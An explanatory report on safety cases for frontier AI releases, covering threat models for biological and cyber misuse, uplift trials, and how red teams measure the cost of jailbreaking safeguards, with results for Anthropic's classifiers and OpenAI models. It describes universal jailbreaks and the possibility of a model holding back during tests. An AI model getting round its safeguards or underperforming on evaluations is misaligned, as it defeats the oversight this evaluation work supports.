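# Safety cases for releasing frontier AI models: what evidence about safeguards should count, and how to weigh it

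## What is a safety case for releasing a frontier AI model?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries write one before a major decision, such as whether to build or license a plant. AI developers have recently adopted safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because some of these may be able to help a person carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The developers are deciding whether to release a model, and to whom.

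Unlike other safety paperwork, a safety case reaches a conclusion about an outcome, namely that the risk from a system is low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with conclusions about a product (the design meets a standard) and about a process (the developer used the best available testing methods). A developer could truthfully report both and still release a dangerous model. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the test results make it reasonable to believe that the risk is low enough, and the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. An internal or outside reviewer then checks the case before it goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

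### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and they sketch one for an imaginary frontier model. (They add that the sketch only illustrates the form and might not be sound for any real system.)

The objective is the requirement that the developer tries to show the system meets. In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in ten million. Other industries often set two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, risk below the lower one requires no further action, and for risk in between, the operator must take every reasonable measure to reduce it. An objective can also be a comparison, as when a maker of self-driving cars argues that its car is at least as safe as a human driver. Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to settle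 for vaguer objectives, such as the absence of "unacceptable risk", and so far developers have mostly done so.

The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The reviewer has to check that the claims do add up to the objective and that the evidence supports each one. For example, well-supported claims about five routes to harm establish very little if there is a sixth route that nobody listed. Practitioners call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater.

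Evidence is the observable facts that support the claims. In the sketch, it includes the model's test results, a report by outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, experts' opinions on which abilities are dangerous, and a forecast of how much more capable the model could become after release.

The fourth part, the scope, sets the conditions under which the argument holds, which is why that forecast matters. The imaginary model is open to anyone with a free online account, and an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people build around the model, plus a set amount of further training. Once improvements use up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Wider access can also require a new case, because an argument that was sound for a hundred vetted testers may not hold for a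 public launch.

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance used to mean that a manufacturer followed specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* lists defence, rail and healthcare among the industries that now use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) reports that they also appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas. They appeal for AI because nobody yet knows which precautions are enough, so nobody can write good rules, whereas a developer who has to argue for an outcome can choose whatever precautions suit the model. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence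 on how well safety cases have worked in other industries, and some critics think they create false assurance.

### Why a more capable model needs a different argument

The simplest safety case for releasing a model is an inability argument, the claim that the model is not good enough at anything dangerous to matter. The AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. Whoever writes the case first splits the total risk into "risk models", each with an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In one example, a person without expert skills uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest of these scenarios need testing, on the reasoning that a model that fails at them will very likely fail at the harder ones. The writer then chooses practice tasks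 to represent the real attacks, runs the model on them, and explains why a reader can trust the result. This explanation includes evidence that the testers drew out the model's full ability and that the model was not holding back.

Reduced to its skeleton, the reasoning is:

1. To cause the harm with the model's help, an attacker needs some ability *A* from it.
2. The model does not have *A*.
3. So releasing the model does not add an unacceptable risk.

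A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Once a model crosses it, the second premise is false. The conclusion might still be true, but the developer must instead support it with a safeguards argument, which is that the model has *A* but people who would use *A* to do harm cannot access it.

In practice the inability argument fails somewhat earlier. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in it should fall as test scores approach the threshold, because doubts begin to matter, such as whether the practice tasks represent the real ability or whether the threshold is in the right place. Google has reached this stage. In October 2026 it reported that it "cannot rule out" that its new model Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's critical levels for cyberattacks and for harmful biological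 information (quoted in thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google did not find that Argon has the dangerous abilities, but the developer has to be able to assert premise 2, and "cannot rule out" is too weak to support it.

Inability arguments and safeguard arguments need very different evidence. If a model lacks an ability, the intentions and ingenuity of its users hardly matter. Whether safeguards hold depends on who is attacking them, for how long and with how much money, and attackers learn from each other. The developer therefore has to infer from how particular people did in a test how others will do. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues judged the methods for inability arguments to be relatively well established, while models' refusals of harmful requests had so far "proved easy to circumvent". They concluded that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system until an adequate safety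 case for it is possible. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to make a version of the older inability argument, that the model is not capable of setting out to cause harm itself.

### The safeguards and how they fail

A safeguard is any measure that stops users from getting harmful help from a released model. Developers also call these "mitigations". The list in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the safety policy of Google's AI laboratory, covers most of the usual ones:

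- Refusal training comes after the model's main training. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones.
- Input and output classifiers are separate programs that check what users send and what the model sends back, and block what looks dangerous. They can catch a harmful answer when refusal training has failed.
- Identity checks require users to show who they are, sometimes only for the riskier uses. They also make it harder for someone to return under another name.
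- Account bans cut off users whom the developer's monitoring has caught seeking harmful help. A ban does nothing about the answers a person already has, but it can interrupt a project that needs many of them.
- Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who find a way round the safeguards and report it to the developer.
- Patching is the repair that follows, in which the developer retrains the model or updates the classifiers so that a known method stops working.

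Developers stack these measures so that an attacker who gets past one still faces others. According to thezvi, the safeguards on Argon include several kinds of classifier, monitors that check the model's written reasoning, and enforcement against accounts after launch.

All of this assumes that the model stays on the developer's computers. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can remove most of the safeguards, as Google DeepMind noted in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company therefore treats security against theft as a separate requirement and recommends a security level for each capability threshold.

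A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Safety cases give universal jailbreaks special attention because severe harm usually takes more than one answer. Without one, an attacker working through a long project has to find a new jailbreak for each question, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak only has to be found once, and testers can try to measure how much that would cost. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably.

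### Google DeepMind's procedure

A safety case concerns one model, while a safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its models and sets out when the company needs a safety case. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. It sets out the following procedure for misuse by people outside the company.

It begins with inherent risk, the risk the model would pose with no safeguards. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company compares the model's abilities with its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. One of them covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to bring "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", tests based on its threat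 models, which describe who might cause harm, by what steps, and where the model would help. The testers try to give the model the kinds of tools and computing power that later users are likely to give it. The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that a model does not reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. It repeats the full assessment for a new version of the same model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

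A model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable to release. That is an inability argument in one step.

When a model reaches a threshold, the company assembles safeguards and assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with them in place. Staff test the safeguards with automated evaluations and red teams (people whose job is to try to defeat them), improve the safeguards, and test again. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must add a safety case. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe, and these require a residual risk assessment but no safety case. A governance body inside the company reviews the material, and the company releases the model only if that body finds the residual risk acceptable. After release, the company may revise the assessment, the safety case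 and the safeguards in response to monitoring and reported incidents. Any material change to the safety case goes back to the governance body.

The safety case's role in this sequence has changed slightly. In the 2025 version, it was the document the governance body had to approve before general release. It now supplements the residual risk assessment, though reviewers still see it. The work on Argon seems to follow much the same order. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presents threat modelling and capability assessment for each domain before a chapter on how much the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack.

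Google DeepMind names five things that the residual risk assessment could take into account:

1. The effectiveness of the safeguards. Tests on the protected model might show, for example, that attackers are unlikely to get round them.
2. The likelihood and consequences of misuse, and of someone circumventing or disabling the safeguards. Gains in the model's capability after the assessment belong here too.
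3. The scope of the deployment, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one.
4. The capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, a new release is less likely to add much risk.
5. The record of past incidents, including whether people often or rarely try to misuse models at this level.

The word "could" does not commit Google DeepMind to any of the five considerations in particular. The first, better safeguards, makes an attack harder. The last three are a narrower release, a less well-protected rival and a record of few misuse attempts, and each can make the same safeguards acceptable without improving them. Google DeepMind openly accepts this, saying that where attempts at misuse are rare, the safeguards "would not have to be so strong". Argon is an example of the third consideration,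 a narrower release. The Indian Express, in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* (2026), reported that the model went first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, with paying customers next and a wider rollout later. Each step changes the scope of the release, so the argument needs to be reviewed again.

The fourth consideration uses a different baseline from the thresholds. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds to a world without generative AI, but the final decision depends on how much this release increases the likelihood of harm in a world where rival models are already available. A model could therefore cross a critical level even if releasing it would add almost nothing to the likelihood of harm.

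The company also does not put a number on "acceptable". It says its assessments will often involve subjective analysis and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI's wording is no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which an internal OpenAI group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Standards this loose depend heavily on the people who apply them, and an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that framework's governance section "thin".

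The five considerations organise most of what follows. But we first have to specify who is attacking the safeguards and what the attackers want, because how well the safeguards hold depends on both.

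## Which attackers and which harms must the safeguards be tested against?

A developer settles this question by writing a threat model. Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, and his co-authors show how in Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary AI assistant is already too capable for an inability argument. The work goes roughly as follows:

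1. Choose a harm. The developer picks a class of harm, such as biological weapons, and the amount of expected harm that the release must not exceed.
2. Trace the routes to it. Experts narrow the broad category to specific routes, for example from cyberattacks in general to writing a computer virus.
3. Find the steps where the model would help. Tests of the unprotected model show which steps it makes easier.
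4. Describe the attacker, meaning their skill, money and patience.
5. Write the harmful requests. These are the questions an attacker on this route would need answered, and testers later try to get the protected model to answer them.

The last step needs the most care because every later result depends on these requests. Clymer and his co-authors recommend that the requests cover each stage of the route, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. They also withhold the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, who might otherwise produce safeguards that block these requests and little else.

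### The novice with $30,000

The attacker in this example is a novice, a person working alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Each part of the description affects the tests. The testers must be better at evading safeguards than the average novice, or their failures would be little evidence that novices would fail too. They get at least the resources a novice would have, including money to buy jailbreaks from other people. Patience matters because the developer allows itself a month to repair a broken safeguard. That is fast enough if an attempt to cause harm takes several months, but too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause it within days.

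The budget is realistic for most terrorists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin, so a threat model built around novices leaves out a group like that.

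### Describing other attackers

Developers describe their attackers in very different ways. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind described "low to medium resourced actors", while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. The same test result could therefore mean different things when reported by different developers.

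To address this, Zhang proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker before testing starts, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Each attribute has four or five tiers. The table uses these attributes to describe the novice and Zhang's two worked examples, a radicalised graduate researcher and a small criminal group.

| Attribute | Novice | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
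|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Not stated | Little beyond consumer chatbots | Intermediate |
| Knowledge of the field | Little or none | Graduate training in microbiology | Limited knowledge of the target |
| Organisation | Alone | Alone | Five people, informal leadership |
| Equipment | Not stated | Shared university laboratory | Commercial tools, rented infrastructure |
| Money | Under $30,000 | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
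| Time | Over two weeks | One to six months | One day to one week |

Filling in the table reveals two important gaps in the description of the novice. A novice who can use a laboratory needs different help from one who can't.

The profiles also require different tests. The graduate researcher already knows the biology, so there is no point in testing whether the model can recite it. Zhang suggests instead testing whether the model helps with planning, using PhD-level biologists as participants. For the criminal group, the developer should test whether the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions. The tiers are still open to interpretation. Zhang places the researcher in the tier for people who run their own AI models, but describes someone who has barely gone beyond ordinary chatbots.

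A skilled group is harder to stop because an expert has fewer gaps to fill, so may need fewer answers, and can tell which answers are wrong. The developer would need testers with more expertise, money and time. Even those testers may not be enough if the attacker is a state, because no developer can safely assume that its contractors are more competent than an intelligence service.

The alternative is to argue that the model adds little to what such attackers can already do, which is an inability argument for those attackers alone. The example safety case depends on this kind of argument. It claims, based on experts' reading of the capability tests, that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices. That claim is getting harder to support. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs"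 develop weapons of mass destruction.

### How much the model would help

How strong the safeguards must be depends on what an attacker would gain by getting past them. Suppose, for illustration, the unprotected model would save a novice 100 hours but getting around the safeguards takes 300. The novice is better off without the model. If the model would save 1,000 hours, the same safeguards are too weak. Hours are the wrong measure if the novice would never have succeeded alone. The developer therefore needs evidence of uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm that comes from having the model.

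Automated tests are the easiest source of evidence to collect, and they can be repeated on each new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts write the questions, whereas a novice might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

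In expert probing, a specialist questions the model at length and judges how dangerous its answers are. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes one such test by the Stanford microbiologist David Relman. He told the New York Times that the chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", which he found chilling. Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy, quoted in Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, replied that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. Relman's experience is good evidence that the model offers dangerous ideas unprompted, but weaker evidence about uplift, because he has expertise that a novice lacks and nobody tried the same task without the model.

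A human uplift trial makes that comparison by giving one group the model and another only the internet, then measuring how well each does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

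Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On the virology test, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with models and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. Those latest models are newer than the ones the novices used, which partly explains the gap. Even so, a model's own score is a poor guide to how well a novice will do with its help.

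### The laboratory trial

The main evidence from a physical laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models.

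The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI companies' safety classifiers were off, so the result is better evidence about inherent risk than about residual risk.

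Hong and his co-authors preregistered completion of the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as the main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

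The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose afterwards. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The best guess is therefore a modest benefit. It is quite possible that there was no benefit, and a benefit above 2.6-fold is unlikely.

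The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect of those models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and his co-authors warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The tasks were also easier than a real attempt in one respect, since the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

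The models in the trial are also old. It ran from June to August 2025, with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. Whether the result still holds depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn by doing, and better chatbots might not change that much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that 2026 models advise more accurately, which removes part of the barrier.

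*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that inexperience was never much of a defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge.

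No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, and one would be valuable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A repeat with novices would still not test trained biologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on the user's existing expertise.

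### Where a threat model can miss something

Some harms can be caused in so many ways that no set of requests can cover them all. As with inability arguments, the developer can test only the easiest cases. Clymer and his co-authors suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or that closely resemble innocent work. Experiments or expert judgement must then support applying the results to the rest of the category.

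Attackers can also ask for dangerous information in innocent-looking ways. The example safety case partly addresses this by letting testers word, split and reorder requests however they like, and by scoring the information they end up with, so a harmless-looking request still counts if the answer is useful to an attacker. But an attacker can also collect pieces from several companies' models, which a test of one model will not reveal. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Because much of this information has legitimate uses, the figure is not a failure rate for the most dangerous requests, but it does suggest that safeguards let through a good deal of information that could help an attacker.

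Harms that need only a few answers from the model are harder still. The effort needed to evade safeguards is most informative when an attacker needs many answers over weeks. If three answers are enough, a lucky attacker may get them in one afternoon, and fixing the safeguards the next day would be too late. Clymer et al. leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

Relman would not name the pathogen or the company involved in his test, for fear of inspiring someone. For the same reason, a developer may not want to show its testers the real requests. It can give them safer substitutes, but it must then justify the swap, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards as thoroughly on the substitutes as on the real requests. Outsiders who can see neither set can hardly check this. Zhang acknowledges that secrecy may reduce the spread of hazardous information, but it also makes results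 hard to verify or compare. A developer could at least publish the skill, budget and time of the attacker in its tests, since these reveal nothing about how to cause the harm.

### Why cyberattacks need a different threat model

Most of this evidence concerns biology, where an attacker has to turn advice into physical work. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so the model may be able to carry out some of the steps itself. A realistic automated test is therefore more informative about cyberattacks than a virology quiz is about biological weapons. But a developer that spends too little on the test will underestimate what a well-funded criminal group could do. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could generate more text while working on them.

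The attacker is often different as well. Amazon's policy refers to a non-expert for biological weapons but a "moderately skilled actor" for cyberattacks. Harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones, because a company testing its own defences asks for much the same help as an intruder. There is also less time to respond. According to figures from the security company Mandiant that Zhang cites, intruders in 2025 had typically been inside a system for 14 days before detection, and in about 42% of cases for no more than a week. Those figures exclude preparation before the break-in, but an attacker working on that timescale could finish well within the month that the example safety case allows for repairing a safeguard.

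## What does red-teaming show about the strength of safeguards?

Once the developer has chosen the type of attacker and the harmful requests to test, the red team can start work on the protected model. A developer can easily run an exercise that finds nothing by hiring weak testers, giving them an afternoon, and paying them the same whether or not they break the safeguards. A reviewer therefore has to examine how the developer set up the test before drawing conclusions from the result.

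### What makes the exercise count as evidence

Clymer and colleagues take much of their advice on red teams from Principles for Safeguard Evaluation, which the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2025. They want getting past the safeguards to be easier for the testers than it will be for a real attacker. If it is, the effort the testers needed is a lower limit on the effort an attacker will need.

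Clymer and his co-authors hire contractors for their record of evading safeguards, and they open a public competition to bring in a wider range of people. Variety matters because specialists who learned the same techniques tend to miss the same weaknesses.

Testers' pay has to reward success. The contractors get a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while competition entrants earn money only for answered requests. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, since people get bored and stop looking for new attacks. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, because a shareholder may gain from failing to break the safeguards if the release then goes ahead. Testers should also lose something when they trip the monitoring, because a real attacker would lose an account.

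Testers also need at least the access and information that attackers will have. If a developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly at launch, testers without that description face a harder target than the public will. Some developers also give testers "grey-box" access, which shows them part of how the system works, such as which classifier blocked a message. This helps make up for a shortage of time, since a developer with a launch date usually has only weeks for testing, while an attacker can spend months on a long project. Clymer and his co-authors address the same shortage by keeping the red team at work after release, when it can spend months on a search.

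Red-teamers should test the safeguards that will ship, or weaker ones. This condition is easy to break by accident. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped the Institute from checking the final version. That version may well be stronger, but the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier one.

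A related mistake is to train the safeguards on the red team's attacks. This makes them good at stopping those testers, but perhaps not other attackers. Clymer et al. allow this training only as part of the routine patching that will continue after release.

### Grading the answers

A jailbroken model sometimes gives a vague or wrong answer, so counting broken refusals would exaggerate the danger. Clymer et al. instead score each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). They consider three ways of running this:

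- The testers do not know the right answer and lose points for wrong submissions. This is the most realistic option, since a novice who acts on bad information loses time too.
- The testers do not know the answer but can submit as often as they like, up to once every five minutes. Anthropic used this approach in a bug bounty.
- The testers see the answer in advance and only have to make the model produce it. This is the easiest for them and so the most cautious for the developer.

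The first two stop working properly when testers already know the answers, for example because they saw the same requests in an earlier round. The example safety case uses the second.

For cyberattacks, a developer can measure what a jailbroken model can do. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol using a set of hacking tasks called CyberGym. The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies its release, describes the best universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's own automated search. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the initial safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further safeguards, it solved 0%. The 0% result is good evidence that the added safeguards work against this jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that they would work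 against a new one.

### From hours to an evasion-cost curve

Evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered. Clymer et al. plot it for each tester as a curve of requests answered against hours spent. Here is an invented example with 100 requests and two testers.

| Hours spent | Requests answered, tester A | Requests answered, tester B |
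|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 90 |

Tester A needs a new trick for every request and spends about two hours on each. Tester B makes no progress for 40 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer nearly every request. If the developer had stopped the exercise at 40 hours, it would have counted B as a failure and A as the greater concern. Averaging the two results would also mislead, because the next attacker can copy B's method and skip the first 40 hours.

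An attacker who gets answers to 90 of 100 requests might still fail if the other ten all concern one necessary stage of the attack. To account for this, Clymer et al. suggest a stricter score, which counts only the requests answered in the category with the fewest answers.

Account bans complicate the measurement because testers who kept getting banned would spend time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open in the main test and tells testers when they would have been banned. A second red team works only on getting past the identity checks, to find out how long a banned person needs to get back in. Experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods, which the testers cannot try. The developer then adds the time to the main curve. If tester B would have received four bans, and each return took 15 hours,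 B's 90 answers would take 120 hours instead of 60.

Tests of patching need a similar correction. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through all the requests in an afternoon, before a daily patch arrives. A real attacker might use only three answers a day, because they spend the rest of the day on other work, and so would get far fewer answers before the patch. In the example, the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes first. If testers find too few jailbreaks to test the patching, the developer can make several variations of one they did find and give each tester a different one.

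The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* splits the work up like this because testing every safeguard at once is often too hard. This approach assumes that the separate results can be combined to show how well the safeguards work together. But an attacker who fears a ban may ask fewer and more careful questions, and neither test would fully capture that.

Published results rarely include a whole curve. They usually give the time until the first universal jailbreak, which corresponds to the bend in tester B's curve.

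### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic ran the best-known early red-teaming campaign to test classifiers it had trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but that version refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to ship.

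Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, followed in January 2026. Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of testing found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

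These campaigns show that safeguards can make finding a universal jailbreak take hundreds or thousands of hours of mostly unsuccessful work by volunteers, but also that a crowd can put in those hours quickly.

### Government tests of OpenAI's models

Xander Davies leads the red team at the AI Security Institute. He says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team has worked with Anthropic on its classifiers and with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. In each case, the team found attacks and helped fix them.

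BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that the Institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its engineering, policies or classifiers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested ChatGPT Agent for security flaws. A list of vulnerabilities is very useful for fixing them, but it is little evidence of how strong the safeguards were before or after the fixes unless it includes how many hours each vulnerability took to find.

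The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a clearer result. Press reports in August 2026 said that the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in the model, and OpenAI's system card confirms this. The Institute could read the written reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. OpenAI improved the system after each set of findings, but the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some supported long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.

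OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the Institute still expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model to the general public anyway.

That decision is defensible only if the safety case never relied on universal jailbreaks being absent. OpenAI accepts that some probably exist for any model, and aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. The Institute's testers needed hours, but they are specialists and had information that outsiders lack, so an ordinary criminal on the outside should need longer. The argument depends on how much longer, which OpenAI does not say. Even if outsiders would need weeks on average, that delay gives little protection once one of them posts the method online.

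OpenAI also worries less about one-off jailbreaks, because a cyberattack with an AI model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the jailbreaks the Institute found, which were universal.

### Are safeguards getting stronger?

Red-teaming provides decent evidence that safeguards are getting stronger. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports the same trend, with the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rising from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. But the Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and protection varies greatly between models.

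The 2026 results do not obviously continue the trend. Six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol are similar to the Institute's times at the end of 2025. But the figures may come from different domains, and the testers had different access, so the results do not show that progress has stopped. The testers have also improved. If the same team with better tools still needs several hours, the safeguards have probably got stronger, even though the time has not increased.

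The next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to be a real improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that unlocked behaviour OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. Jailbreaks from earlier models did not achieve this either. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

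The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol may overstate how much the safeguards improved, because Astra's private testers may have had less information to work with. Private testers of the earlier model could read the safety monitor's reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI mentions only feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

Press coverage can blur the difference between testing a model and testing its safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a later model broke into the Institute's simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The Institute ran that test without the public version's cyber guardrails, so the result is evidence about the model's inherent risk, not its safeguards. The result still affects how much a jailbreak matters. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the same test, so an attacker would gain much more by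 jailbreaking one of the newer models.

### What a test that finds nothing proves

A null result is a test in which no successful attack was found. Statisticians have a simple rule for this situation. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

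(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

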